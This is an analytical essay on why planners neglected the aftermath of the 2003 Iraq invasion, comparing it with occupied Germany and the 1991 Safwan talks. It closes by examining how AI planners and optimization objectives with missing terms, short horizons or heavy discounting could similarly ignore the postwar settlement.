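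Peterson wrote his account after the war, and the staff had not agreed on how serious the problem was. But officials from the land command told RAND much the same in interviews. McKiernan's choice is easy to defend if his force was fixed, since he had to win the battle before he could manage the peace. The more important mistake came earlier, when planners and political leaders set the size of the force without asking how many troops the aftermath would need.

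McKiernan approved a second plan, ECLIPSE II, to follow COBRA II. It had gone through 15 revisions by mid-March, and the final coordinating draft appeared on 12 April, three days after Baghdad fell. The planners foresaw that the coalition would have to move its forces around the country after the main fighting, but they still assumed that Iraqi officials would keep local and regional services running and that the existing legal system would help maintain order. They also calculated how many brigades security would require, but they assumed effective local police and counted only the units already available. The calculation therefore showed how to spread the existing force across Iraq but could not have shown that the force was too small.

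Politicians who relied on the Iraqi police had support from intelligence and military assessments. The source notes to *Final Preparations for War and its Aftermath*, a chapter of the memoir by Douglas Feith, then the Pentagon's policy chief, cite a January 2003 National Intelligence Council paper that described the local police and regular army as less tainted by Saddam than other agencies and able to help with law enforcement. Central Command also counted on "well-rooted" police and courts in a paper dated 1 March. Feith had an interest in showing that others shared the error, but both papers predate the war. The notes also list a Pentagon memo of 9 February on maintaining public order during combat, so the subject had reached senior officials.

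### A planning team without authority

In December 2002, Central Command rehearsed the invasion in an exercise called Internal Look. Retired General Gary Luck, a senior adviser, asked what the military would do in Phase IV, the postwar phase, and nobody had a ready answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff responded by creating Task Force IV, a team of 58 people plus a commander. The team was to plan the postwar military headquarters and then become its core.

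The postwar planning team assembled in Florida in January 2003, about ten weeks before the invasion. The services had to find staff for it while preparing for war, and its political adviser was an expert on China. Its commander, Brigadier General Steven Hawkins, had one star and was dealing with three- and four-star generals. After about two weeks the team moved to Kuwait, before it had built working relationships with civilian agencies. The land command, which already had its own postwar planners, regarded the newcomers as an imposition and did not give them the war plans until late February.

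Task Force IV also lacked instructions on policy. RAND found that the planners relied on public statements, particularly Feith's testimony to the Senate on 11 February. Feith promised that the United States would stay as long as necessary and leave as soon as possible, which gave them little to work with. They got no reply to a list of ten unresolved issues they sent up on 21 February, including which law and currency Iraq would use, who would vet officials and which groups could join an interim government.

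McKiernan disbanded the team in the last week of March, while the invasion was under way. About half of its members joined the new civilian reconstruction office, and others scattered across the land command. No office took charge of the team's documents. The army's V Corps, one of the main invading formations, eventually had to become the postwar headquarters while it was still fighting and then conducting stability operations.

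### Civilian plans that never came together

In Washington, a committee of officials from the main agencies met three times a week from August 2002. It dealt mostly with preparations for combat, such as bases and permission to fly over other countries. A working group on relief and reconstruction produced detailed plans for refugees, food and medicine, but its plans for rebuilding stayed vague because its members expected Iraqis to maintain stability themselves.

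The best civilian planning went into a humanitarian emergency that did not occur, partly because the campaign moved so fast that it left food supply networks largely intact. The US Agency for International Development had asked Central Command to spare telephone exchanges and as much of the power system as it could. The military took great care over infrastructure, which shows that planners could adjust the combat phase for the sake of the peace, but they did not take the same care over the institutions that guarded and ran that infrastructure.

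The State Department's Future of Iraq Project was the government's broadest study of postwar Iraq. Powell approved it in February 2002, and Congress gave it $5 million. Seventeen working groups brought Iraqis together to discuss topics from public finance to justice, and their papers filled 13 volumes and more than 2,000 pages. According to RAND, the papers could have been the basis for a plan, but they did not set priorities or assign responsibilities. Some later accounts instead describe them as a finished plan that the Pentagon threw away. Senior officials suspected that the State Department opposed the war, and the project could not formally brief other agencies until October 2002.

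The Pentagon expanded its small Iraq office in August 2002 and gave it the bland name Office of Special Plans. The United States was then seeking support at the United Nations, and Feith later explained that an openly named Iraq office "might have undercut our diplomatic efforts". Britain also worried about appearing to have decided on war. Some of the secrecy and delay therefore had a reason beyond neglect, since a government that has not publicly chosen war will find it awkward to recruit people to run the defeated country.

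British planning was little better. Defense planners in London favored a role in southern Iraq partly because it would show commitment to the aftermath, but their analysis did not seem to cover the conditions they would find there or the work they would have to do. In its 2016 report, a public inquiry chaired by Sir John Chilcot judged British preparations for the aftermath wholly inadequate and rejected the defense that the main risks had become visible only in hindsight.

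Bush apparently decided in October 2002 to put the Pentagon in charge of postwar Iraq, hoping to avoid the divided responsibilities that had caused trouble in Afghanistan. The formal directive came only on 20 January 2003, and none of the officials RAND interviewed could explain the delay. The National Security Council staff briefed the president on postwar policy in March, and he approved some of its recommendations after the war had started. Political leaders were responsible for deciding whether the postwar authority would be military or civilian, but they left the question open.

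### The reconstruction office

The January directive created the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance. Its head was Jay Garner, a retired lieutenant general who had run a relief operation for Iraq's Kurds after the 1991 war. He had about two months to build an organization that was supposed to help run a country of 25 million people. The special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction wrote in *Hard Lessons* (2009) that the US government had no established structure for such an undertaking.

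Garner estimated that he needed at least 300 people before leaving for the region, but he left for Kuwait on 16 March with 151 because many agencies had delayed or refused to send staff. Rumsfeld had also told him to dismiss Tom Warrick, who ran the Future of Iraq Project. Losing Warrick removed the best chance of using the project's work.

The office planned for burning oil fields, epidemics and refugees. It also designed small advisory teams for 23 Iraqi ministries. Each team would have a senior coalition official, some Iraqi exiles with technical skills and the most senior Iraqi technocrat left after the removal of Saddam's top appointees. The plan depended on the rest of each ministry's staff coming to work. In February 2003, Garner gathered several hundred officials for two days to test the plans. The meeting exposed the shortage of staff and did not settle who would provide security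 in postwar Iraq.

Garner's office was also separate from the troops. In Kuwait it worked from a Hilton hotel 45 minutes from the land headquarters, and its staff did not see the war plans until shortly before the invasion. They had planned to start rebuilding in Basra as soon as the coalition took the city. In the second week of March, Garner learned that most of the troops would drive straight on to Baghdad instead of staying in the rear to provide security, which made many of his plans useless. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) contrasts this experience with Feith's assurance to Congress that the office would "plug in smoothly" to the military command.

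Garner reached Baghdad on 21 April, nearly two weeks after its fall. Three days later, Rumsfeld told him that Bush meant to appoint L. Paul Bremer as his envoy. Bremer arrived on 12 May to lead the new Coalition Provisional Authority, which had the full legal powers of an occupier and had to govern Iraq. It replaced Garner's office, which had prepared to support Iraqi ministries for a few months, and few of his staff stayed on.

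### The list of 135 tasks

The clearest prewar account of the work ahead came from the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, which had no power to order that work. In October 2002 the institute began a study of what troops would have to do after defeating Saddam. Its team showed early findings to Defense and State Department officials that December. Crane and Terrill (2003) published the full study, *Reconstructing Iraq*, in February, the month before the invasion.

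Planning for Iraq contrasted with planning for Germany, where the Allies began detailed occupation planning two years before the surrender in 1945. Within three months of the surrender, Allied units had disarmed the German forces, sent home or cared for four million prisoners and refugees, and reestablished police and courts. The land command's planners reused the plan's name, ECLIPSE, in 2003. In the 1991 Gulf War, the general commanding the US Third Army could get no useful help with planning for prisoners, refugees and hospital beds. He complained that he had received a "dripping bag of manure" that nobody else wanted.

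Crane and Terrill thought the smaller interventions of the recent past were a better guide. In Panama, only 13 years before the preparations for Iraq, planners assigned a single military police battalion to run a detention center, guard convoys and key sites, and stand ready to restore law and order. The battalion could not cope when looting spread.

The core of the study was a table of 135 tasks needed to build and sustain a state, sorted into 21 categories. It showed who should do each task at each of four stages: providing security, stabilizing the country, building institutions, and handing over power. By RAND's count, the military would be solely responsible for 70 tasks in the first stage, which could last up to six months, and would share another 28 with civilians, giving it a role in almost three-quarters of the total. This contradicts Franks's assumption that civilians could take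 over soon after the battle.

The study also warned that Iraq's ethnic, tribal and religious divisions could produce a civil war, and that US troops might have to judge disputes they could barely understand. It expected violent resistance to become more likely the longer the troops stayed, yet it also expected the work to take years. Crane and Terrill proposed passing each task to civilians as early as practicable and then to Iraqis fairly quickly, once measurable standards had been met. They did not show that this could be done before resentment turned into resistance, and perhaps nobody could have.

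Others gave similar advice. In December 2002 a working group of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that the United States might "lose the peace, even if it wins the war". In January 2003 the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked for a security force trained for policing, international police officers, and a team of judges and prosecutors. To provide them, the United States would have needed money and people before the invasion, when officials still expected Iraqis to do most of the work.

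### How many troops the aftermath needed

The estimates of how many troops postwar Iraq would require differed by more than a factor of ten. RAND reports these figures:

| Who gave the figure, and for what | Troops |
|---|---|
| Administration officials, force remaining by fall 2003 | 30,000–40,000 |
| Task Force IV, minimum for its planned headquarters | about 200,000 (US only) |
| Franks, stability operations | up to 250,000 |
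| Task Force IV, in reply to the Army's chief of staff | 300,000–500,000 |
| RAND, applying the ratio of troops to people in Kosovo | 526,000 |

On 25 February 2003 the Army chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that securing postwar Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called this estimate "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war.

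Wolfowitz's intuition fails because the number of troops needed to beat an army depends on that army's size and quality, while the number needed to keep order grows with the population. Better weapons can reduce the first number, but keeping order requires soldiers or police on many streets at the same time. Bosnia and Kosovo each had around 20 foreign soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants at the start of their peace operations. The same ratio in Iraq would have required about 500,000. Even the 250,000 troops in Franks's plan would have provided only 10 per 1,000. The actual figure was 6.6. It was lower in Baghdad, a city of 6.2 million, where RAND assumed that the units could put about 15,000 soldiers on active security duty, or 2.4 per 1,000.

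These ratios are a rough guide, because they come from a few cases in much smaller countries and the number of troops needed varies with terrain, the level of violence and how much the population and neighboring states support the resistance. The intervention in Haiti had only 3.5 soldiers per 1,000 people. But planners who made the comparison in 2002 would have seen that they were relying on either a very cooperative population or a working Iraqi police force.

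Franks's plan had at least allowed the force to grow until it met the end-state objectives. When US troops entered Baghdad, Franks and Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements. Nobody consulted the planning staffs in the theater, and one officer told RAND that V Corps would have preferred the troops to keep coming. In effect, the two men ended the flow of reinforcements once the coalition had won the battle, though under the plan it should have continued until Iraq was stable.

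Planners had counted on whole Iraqi army units surrendering and then helping with security, but most of Saddam's troops went home with their weapons. RAND suggests that a larger invading force might have compelled more of them to surrender.

### Looting, two orders and an insurgency

Looting began almost as soon as Baghdad fell. US troops had no orders to establish law and order, and may have been too few to do it anyway, so they stood by while looters destroyed facilities that the coalition had deliberately not bombed. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded V Corps, said afterwards that he had not foreseen this. He said that when the coalition removed the regime, "everything below it fell apart". The people who guarded the ministries and ran the water plants and power grid had gone home.

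On 1 May Bush declared that major combat was over. *On Point*, the Center for Army Lessons Learned's history of the invasion, treats the war to remove the regime as finished but acknowledges that the coalition had not achieved the campaign's strategic goal.

Bremer then issued two orders that removed much of what remained of the old state. Order 1, dated 16 May 2003, barred members of the top four ranks of Saddam's Ba'ath party from public employment. The National Security Council staff had also recommended removing senior Ba'athists, about 25,000 people or just over 1 percent of the government payroll, but wanted officials to judge them individually and keep those who made a good enough case. Bremer's order dismissed people for their party rank alone, although he could make exceptions.

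Order 2, of 23 May, dissolved the armed forces and the defense ministry. This went against almost every earlier plan. The council's staff had advised keeping regular units in their barracks and using them for reconstruction, because demobilization would put hundreds of thousands of soldiers on the street at once. Task Force IV and the Office of Special Plans had also expected to keep most of the army. Bremer and his defenders have argued that the army had already dissolved itself. This is largely true of its units, but its officers and men also learned from the order that the coalition would not call them back. Responsibility for internal security now fell to a police service that had been weak and corrupt under Saddam.

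The insurgency grew quickly in the mainly Sunni west. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, traces its first members to former officials and officers, tribal leaders, criminals and businesspeople. Many came from a community that had lost its position at the top of the state. They were not following a plan Saddam had prepared. Some of the anger predated both orders. US soldiers killed 15 Iraqis in Fallujah on 28 April, and many people there thought the soldiers had used force unnecessarily.

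Monthly attacks on coalition forces rose from several hundred in June 2003 to around a thousand in November, and monthly US deaths in hostile incidents rose from 15 to 58. On 19 August foreign jihadists bombed the UN headquarters in Baghdad, and the UN cut its foreign staff from 650 to 40. Ten days later a car bomb in Najaf killed 85 people, including Ayatollah Mohammad Baqir al-Hakim, a Shia leader thought willing to work with the Americans. The attacks drove away the civilian help that the plans had relied on and removed a possible partner in a settlement.

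RAND's researchers infer that the insurgency would have had less room to grow if the coalition had imposed security from the day Saddam fell. They accept that nobody can prove this, and they do not claim that better plans would have made Iraq peaceful. Like Gideon Rose, they want planners to work backwards from the political result, but they would also do without separate phases, because planning each in turn hides how one affects the next. They also want planners to challenge even reasonable assumptions and prepare in case they fail.

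### Could better planning have prevented the insurgency?

There is some disagreement about how much anyone could have known. Hooker, a senior intelligence analyst at Central Command, described the command's prewar work in a study for the Washington Institute. A review of the study in Middle East Quarterly concludes that every agency was at fault and that almost no one foresaw what Iraq would be like after Saddam. This is compatible with the record of warnings. Different groups predicted looting, terrorism, sectarian conflict and resentment of the occupiers, but even Peterson's colleagues assumed that there would be local police. But planners did not need a perfect forecast to prepare for the possibility that the police would disappear, as had happened in Panama.

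Byman asks whether a well-planned invasion could have avoided an insurgency. He imagines 400,000 NATO troops trained in counterinsurgency entering Iraq in October 2003. In this scenario, they call the Iraqi army back to help keep order, an Iraqi government formed in advance takes over, and the coalition removes only a few dozen of Saddam's officials. This version corrects nearly every mistake critics have identified, and he asks whether the United States could really have carried it out.

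He accepts much of the critics' case. In his view, five mistakes made a bad situation much worse: sending too few troops, failing to plan fully for the occupation, disbanding the army, having no government in waiting and removing too many Ba'athists. Better choices would have made a full insurgency less likely, and smaller if it happened. But he thinks the occupation would probably have been very costly and violent anyway, because the coalition was taking over a divided society after years of war, sanctions and misrule. He compares looking for a single cause to explaining a car crash in which a drunken teenager drove a worn-out car along a bad road in heavy traffic.

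Part of his argument is that some alternatives would have created different enemies. For example, keeping Saddam's officers in place might have reassured Sunnis but alarmed the Kurds and Shia whom that army had attacked. He also points out that some important choices came long before the war. The US military had neglected counterinsurgency for years, and by early 2003 no planning staff could have retrained it in time. The Foreign Service Journal mentions critics who trace the failure to the administration's early rejection of nation-building and its decision, later reversed, to close the Army's Peacekeeping Institute.

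Byman admits that nobody will ever know what a better occupation would have achieved. He also acknowledges that he underestimated the number of troops needed when he wrote about Iraq at the time. The long list of mistakes he identifies could mean that there was a lot of room for improvement, or that no real government would have got so many things right. He leans towards the second reading and doubts that changing any one policy would have dramatically altered the early months.

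Haiti offers some support for this caution. Crane and Terrill write that the military had a long time to prepare for the 1994 intervention and had learned from Panama and Somalia. The Pentagon worked closely with civilian agencies and produced a checklist for restoring essential services. The troops largely kept order, although at first their rules prevented them from stopping Haitian police who killed two demonstrators. Good planning helped during the intervention, but it did not produce institutions that could survive after the troops left, and the country soon fell back into chaos.

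In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which an outside power replaced another country's government. They found that such interventions rarely led to democracy, and that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough by itself. They concede that outside powers can succeed in countries with a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some earlier experience of representative government, as in West Germany and Japan after 1945. Iraq in 2003 was poorly placed on all three. Rathmell describes a weak economy, a state that had never fully won over its Kurds and Shia, and a society with little experience of nonviolent politics.

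Their result does not show that Iraq had to collapse into insurgency, because they measured democracy, and a country can be orderly without being democratic. Interveners also choose their targets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an invasion from the problems that prompted it. The study is more useful as a check on the end state in Franks's briefing, a representative government within a few years. Planners could have looked up how often earlier interventions had achieved that and asked whether a more modest settlement was possible. Byman does not consider such a settlement because he treats a democratic Iraq as a fixed aim.

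He considers what governments should conclude from each answer to his question. If the failure came from bad planning, they can plan better next time. If the mistakes were inevitable, they should avoid such occupations whenever possible, and expect great difficulty when they cannot. The staffs working on Iraq could not use their plans to advise against an occupation, because Rumsfeld had asked for a way to remove Saddam by force, so every course of action they compared included an invasion.

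## Why do human planners neglect the aftermath?

The officials who planned the invasion of Iraq had warnings, a list of tasks and troop ratios from earlier interventions, so ignorance alone cannot explain why they prepared so badly for the aftermath. Researchers have offered four main explanations: the way people picture distant events, the habits of armies, conflict between politicians and officers, and the wish to make a war look cheap. Each problem needs a different remedy, and an AI planner would share only some of them.

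Planners outside the United States have also neglected the aftermath. In 1941 Japanese leaders debated the best date for attacking Pearl Harbor and thought through the short-term effects. Tierney, in *Mastering the Endgame of War*, writes that they barely considered how the war would end, although they had chosen the war freely, had time to deliberate and knew that their long-term prospects were doubtful. An explanation based on American institutions or haste is therefore incomplete.

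### Distance in time

The political scientist Aaron Rapport starts from construal level theory, a psychological account of how people picture near and distant events. People tend to picture a near event concretely and think about how they will manage it, but to picture a distant one abstractly and think about why they want it. Someone who agrees in January to give a lecture in November thinks about the importance of the subject, and in late October thinks about the slides and the train. In experiments published in 1998, the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found that students choosing among assignments cared more about how interesting the work was when the deadline was distant, and more about how hard it was when the deadline was close.

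*The Long and Short of It* (Rapport, 2012) applies this to war. A leader considering a sequence of operations judges the opening strikes by whether they are feasible and the occupation by whether its goal is desirable, and so is likely to underestimate the costs and risks of the last steps.

Rapport's main evidence is that most senior policymakers, especially Bush and Rumsfeld, were optimistic when they considered the late stages of the Iraq operation but not when they deliberated over combat plans. People who were optimistic by temperament would have been hopeful about both. Rapport grants that leaders may have been too busy with combat to work on the aftermath, and that institutional bias and friction with the military may have favored some plans over others. He finds these explanations plausible but insufficient because they do not account for what the leaders believed.

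Rapport (2015), in *Waging War, Planning Peace*, extends the argument to four cases: the occupation of Germany, the planned occupation of North Korea in 1950, noncombat work in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, and Iraq. The cases differ in how far in the future the noncombat work lay. In Vietnam it ran alongside the fighting, so the theory implies that leaders would have examined its feasibility more closely than they did in Iraq. But the cases also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing.

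Some people thought very concretely about the aftermath in Iraq equally far in advance. Crane and Terrill drew up their 135 tasks before the war, and the land command's planners worried about borders and looting while the combat plan was still under discussion. Rapport could reply that the aftermath was these people's job, so for them it did not come at the end of a sequence. In that case, a task's place in the sequence matters more than how far off it is, and a government can change that place by assigning people to start from the aftermath.

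Rumsfeld himself is harder to explain. In October 2002 he wrote a memo listing 29 things that could go wrong in Iraq, including that the postwar effort might take eight to ten years instead of two to four. He evidently saw the risk, yet he cut off the reinforcements when Baghdad fell.

Planners looking far ahead can also be wrong about what people will want. In a study for the US Joint Staff, Wright (2025) asks how planners could put themselves in their adversaries' position, and their own, on Day 30, Day 100 or Day 1000. Preferences change once thousands have died on each side. A staff that gets every military estimate right may still misjudge the settlement if it assumes both governments will want in the third year what they wanted in the first week.

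### An army organized for battle

In *Toward an American Way of War*, Echevarria (2004) traces the neglect to habits older than any one administration. He builds on the historian Russell Weigley, who argued that American leaders typically thought a war was over once they had destroyed the enemy's army and occupied its capital, and that negotiations could then begin. Echevarria, then an army officer, calls this a way of battle rather than a way of war. Officers concentrate on winning campaigns and policymakers on the diplomacy around them, so neither group routinely works out how victory will produce the political result.

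He attributes this split partly to preference and partly to civilian control of the military, which separates responsibility for diplomacy from responsibility for combat. The split also existed in nineteenth-century Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke, who led the general staff, accepted that statesmen could set a war's goals and even change them, but insisted that they had no right to interfere in operations.

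Better teaching has not been enough to stop planners from neglecting the aftermath. By 2004 the senior US war colleges were already training students to derive military objectives from strategic ones, but Echevarria thought the lesson had not become established in practice. Schadlow likewise warns in *Organizing to Compete in the Political Terrain* that good doctrine does not guarantee good execution.

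Nadia Schadlow makes the fullest version of the organizational argument in *War and the Art of Governance*. She examines fifteen US Army interventions, from the Mexican War to Afghanistan and Iraq, and finds that the United States never institutionalized what it learned about turning combat gains into political ones. She calls this a denial syndrome. Americans worry about soldiers acting as rulers, dislike anything that resembles colonial government and think civilians should rebuild societies. The army therefore improvises, sometimes very well, and then lets the skill lapse. From 1951 it moved military government into the reserves, which separated the specialists from the active force.

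Neumann (2017), a retired US ambassador who served in Iraq, adds in a review of the book that civil affairs is a separate career, always secondary to fighting. He also highlights Schadlow's argument that it is a "basic fallacy" to divide war into phases, with stabilization coming after combat. In her account of the Mexican War, by contrast, General Winfield Scott kept order in the places he captured while still advancing on Mexico City.

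Neumann largely agrees with Schadlow but sees problems in her proposal to give the army operational control of governance. In the early days in Iraq, US division commanders set up local security forces on their own initiative. In the south, this often strengthened Shia militias, and some of the new forces turned on the Americans in April 2004. Troops in US-supplied uniforms shot at Neumann in Najaf. These commanders were attending to the aftermath, but they lacked political guidance and an understanding of who held power locally. Even a staff with an excellent Phase IV annex could make the same mistake.

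If the army's habits are constant, the organizational account also cannot by itself explain why the army prepared so much better for Germany than for Iraq.

### Politicians and officers who disagree

In *Shaping Strategy* (2008), the political scientist Risa Brooks offers an explanation based on conditions that can vary from war to war. She argues that the quality of a government's strategic assessment depends on how much political and military leaders disagree and which group has more power. Assessment tends to be best when the two groups mostly agree and the political leaders are clearly in charge. It tends to be worst when they disagree and share power, because each group then has reason to withhold information from the other.

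Brooks places the planning for Iraq between these extremes. Rumsfeld clearly had the authority to decide, but he and the army's leaders disagreed deeply about what kind of army the country needed. That disagreement damaged the discussions in which officers could have tested his assumptions.

In Echevarria's account, senior officers argued for a larger postwar force, but civilian officials dismissed the argument as "old-think" or as foot-dragging by a military that resisted reform. The officers were right, but earlier disputes had left them without the credibility to persuade anyone.

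Such friction explains why a warning did not affect a decision. As Rapport objects, it explains less well why the leaders were optimistic in the first place. It also explains little about the 1991 war, when the president and his generals worked together fairly well and still had no plan for Iraq's political future.

### Estimates that would have weakened the case for war

A realistic estimate of what the occupation would require might have reduced political support for the war. Echevarria argues that the administration's aims were incompatible because it wanted to replace a regime, which takes much labor and time, but also to win quickly and cheaply. By his account, it played down the likely cost and dismissed the president's chief economic adviser, Lawrence Lindsey, who had said publicly that the war could cost $100 billion to $200 billion. It also understated how many troops the operation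 would need and for how long, hoping that the United Nations and NATO would make up any shortfall.

This can happen without anyone lying, because an official can avoid commissioning an estimate or accept the most convenient of several. General Maxwell Taylor, whom Flavin quotes, described a milder form of the same incentive that applies in any war. Opponents can attack a senior politician whose recorded forecast proves wrong, and a president who announces specific goals gives the public a way to measure failure. Both are safer stating broad aims such as peace and cooperation, which are of little use to a planning staff.

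Private records can help separate deliberate concealment from sincere error. If leaders promised a short occupation while privately expecting a long one, the motive account would be hard to reject. Rapport's evidence suggests that many of them believed what they said, but people who want a war can persuade themselves that it will be easy.

A better test of whether officials shaded their estimates to win support for the war is to compare their views of combat with their views of the aftermath. A forecast of heavy combat losses would also have weakened the case for war, so officials with that motive should have shaded both estimates. A defender of the motive account could answer that a combat estimate is tested within days, while an occupation estimate is tested only when it is too late to call off the invasion. That answer is reasonable, so the Iraq case alone cannot settle whether motive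 or psychology explains the neglect.

### Germany and Safwan

Planning for the occupation of Germany is the usual counterexample. Kenneth McCreedy, another army officer, reconstructs it in a chapter of Murray (2004), *A Nation at War in an Era of Strategic Change*. Allied staff officers in London began work on what became Operation ECLIPSE in May 1943, more than a year before the Normandy landings.

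Planners in the Second World War had no clearer political guidance than those of 2003. President Roosevelt preferred to keep his options open and did not want to divide the alliance by raising disputes about the postwar order. In February 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower received a directive to strike at the heart of Germany, with instructions on governing enemy territory to follow "at a later date". His chief of staff sent up a list of questions about Germany's government, economy and possible partition. Flavin recounts that the Treasury wanted harsh treatment, while the War Department wanted a quick recovery. Washington issued its first formal national guidance for the postwar period in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered.

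The army did not want the job for long either. Eisenhower set June 1946 as the target for handing over to civilians, but Secretary of State James Byrnes maneuvered to avoid taking charge, and the War Department kept responsibility until 1949. Planners also underestimated the number of prisoners. They expected 900,000 by the end of June 1945, but the Allies held more than five million by early May. One lieutenant with 300 soldiers had to guard 37,000 Germans.

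The Allies could absorb such errors because the United States had 61 divisions in Germany on the day the war in Europe ended. They also started the occupation before the fighting stopped, as planned. Military government teams followed just behind the leading troops from September 1944, when the Allies captured their first German town, so the teams had about eight months of practice before the surrender.

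On 3 March 1991, three days after the shooting stopped in the Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf met Iraqi commanders at Safwan, an airfield in southern Iraq. He had little political guidance, and the talks dealt mainly with military matters such as prisoners and keeping the two armies apart. The Iraqis asked to fly helicopters because the coalition had wrecked their roads and bridges. Schwarzkopf agreed, and Saddam Hussein's forces then used helicopters against rebels. Schwarzkopf also assured the Iraqis that coalition troops would not stay in their country. This gave up a strong means of pressure before anyone in Washington had decided what to ask for in return.

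The UN Security Council took another month to adopt the resolution that served as the final settlement. By then, Flavin writes, the coalition no longer had the power in place to negotiate from overwhelming strength.

The two cases differ most obviously in time. The ground war of 1991 lasted four days, while the planners of the 2003 invasion had more than a year. Echevarria rejects the excuse that Iraq collapsed too fast for them to prepare, because postwar planning was well under way before the invasion and everyone expected a rapid collapse.

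Two other differences seem more important. The Allies intended to abolish the German government, so nobody could assume that Germans would run the country in the meantime. In 1991 Washington could hope that Iraqi officers would remove Saddam, and in 2003 that Iraqi police and ministries would keep working. The United States was also already committed to defeating Germany by 1943, so no official needed a low estimate of what the occupation would require to justify going to war.

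The German record also gives Rapport some support. In 1943 the occupation of Germany was further off than the occupation of Iraq was in 2002, and Roosevelt left it vague, as his theory would suggest for a leader looking at the end of a long sequence. The officers in London planned it in detail because they had orders to. The government had explicitly given the army the task after the North African campaign showed that the State Department lacked the capacity for it.

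### Which causes would a machine share?

These explanations are about human planners, so applying them to AI planners is inference rather than a finding. Three of the causes would probably apply to AI as well.

If political leaders tell an AI planner only that a regime must fall, it has no more information than a human staff would about who should govern next. It may be at a disadvantage, because Eisenhower's chief of staff and Task Force IV at least sent questions to their superiors. Designers could copy that behavior by making the planner withhold its rankings of courses of action until someone specifies the intended settlement, but a hurried user could enter a phrase as vague as "regional stability".

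The division of tasks would carry over to AI planning as well. A military that keeps governance specialists apart from its war planners is likely to buy one program for targeting and another for civil affairs, and someone would still have to compare the two plans.

Planners of both kinds also favor what they can measure. In his introduction to the 2004 volume, Murray writes that US intelligence showed clearly how many tanks, artillery pieces and divisions Iraq had, but failed to explain the country as a human society. A program that learns from such data has thousands of entries on armored vehicles and perhaps none on whether the police in Basra will come to work.

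The human tendency to think vaguely about distant events is less likely to carry over to an AI planner. A formula gives later events whatever weight its designers choose, including a deliberate discount. But the bias could still enter through the designers, who may end the simulation at the fall of the capital because what follows seems vague to them. A language model may also have learned from human writing about war to describe battles in detail and peace in generalities.

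Career incentives don't apply to software directly either, but people still supply its assumptions. An official who wants the war to look cheap can enter a high figure for the share of local police who will stay at their posts, and the software will then recommend a small occupation force, in figures that look very precise. An officer in 2003 could at least object to that assumption in a meeting, but fewer people may know about it when it is one input to a large model.

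Software could worsen one cause of this neglect by speeding up only combat planning. Suppose a staff needs 12 weeks to plan the fighting and 20 weeks to plan the aftermath, starts both together, and its government attacks as soon as the combat plan is ready. The war begins with eight weeks of work on the aftermath left. If software cuts combat planning to one week, 19 weeks are left. Echevarria saw a similar imbalance in the fighting itself. The new American methods could win battles faster, but they included no way to replace a regime with less time or labor.

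Officers freed by the software could work on the aftermath, which would shorten the 20 weeks. Much of that time, though, goes on talks with allies, civilian agencies and possible local leaders, which software can't speed up much. For a large invasion the effect may be small, because moving troops and supplies takes months however fast the staff can plan. The danger is greater when the forces are already in place, as they often are for an air campaign. Even at the speed of human planning, NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than a month in 1999 before its members and their partners addressed what would end the campaign, according to General Wesley Clark, whom Flavin cites.

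## What does mathematical optimization do to aims that lie beyond the last day of fighting?

An AI planner can neglect the settlement even if it has none of a human planner's biases or career interests, as the choice of Fast Plan over Careful Plan showed. Military analysts ran into a related problem in the 1950s, when they used game theory to find the best way to fight an air campaign. Computer scientists have since proved a more general result about what happens to anything an objective leaves out.

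### Two plans for the same war

Suppose a planner has to choose between two plans (all the numbers are invented). Plan A takes 20 days, results in 100 casualties and has a 0.2 chance of a stable settlement. Plan B takes 30 days and results in 150 casualties but has a 0.6 chance, perhaps because the troops secure each town before moving on.

The objective function subtracts one point for each casualty and one for each day. Plan A scores −120 and Plan B scores −180, so the planner picks Plan A. Plan A would still score 60 points higher if it ruled out a settlement.

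Now let a stable settlement be worth V points. This adds 0.2V to Plan A's score and 0.6V to Plan B's. Plan B scores higher if the extra 0.4V is more than 60, so V must exceed 150. Since each casualty subtracts one point, a government that prefers Plan B must think a guaranteed stable settlement is worth more than 150 casualties.

The forecast matters as much as V. If Plan B raised the chance of a settlement only from 0.2 to 0.3, V would have to exceed 600. A government may be reluctant to put a number on peace, but equating a day of fighting with one casualty, as the formula does, already requires a similar judgment.

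A settlement also takes time. Suppose it arrives 36 months later and the discount factor is 0.95 a month. Only about 16 percent of V is left, so V must now exceed about 951. Other discount factors give very different thresholds:

| Discount factor | Share of V left after 36 months | V needed for Plan B to win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 150 |
| 0.99 a month | 70% | about 215 |
| 0.95 a month | 16% | about 951 |
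| 0.99 a day | 0.002% | about 9 million |

The last row shows how a designer could accidentally give the settlement almost no weight. A program that simulates the war day by day applies a factor of 0.99 about 1,095 times in three years. The designer may have chosen that factor with air strikes in mind, where a week's delay reduces a strike's value by only 7 percent.

### How the settlement drops out of the score

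Optimization can leave the settlement out of a plan because the formula has no term for it, because the planning horizon ends too early, or because heavy discounting shrinks its value. Someone checking the formula can tell these mistakes apart.

A missing term is the easiest to spot. Without one, V is zero, and a longer horizon helps only if a failed peace adds to something the formula counts. For example, the attacker might suffer 500 more casualties over three years if there is no stable settlement. The chance of having no stable settlement is 0.8 under Plan A and 0.4 under Plan B, so the expected further casualties are 400 and 200. Plan B now has the lower expected total, at 380 casualties against 520. But because the formula counts only the attacker's casualties, a plan that brings the troops home at once and leaves the country to a civil war might score better still.

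If the horizon comes too early, V has no effect. With a 90-day horizon, a settlement in month 36 adds nothing to either plan, even if V is a million. An official who saw V in the formula could wrongly conclude that the planner was taking the peace into account.

A heavily discounted term still has some effect, and a large enough V can offset the discount. In this example, the chances of 0.2 and 0.6 already reflect the uncertainty of distant outcomes, so designers who discount for that uncertainty would count it twice.

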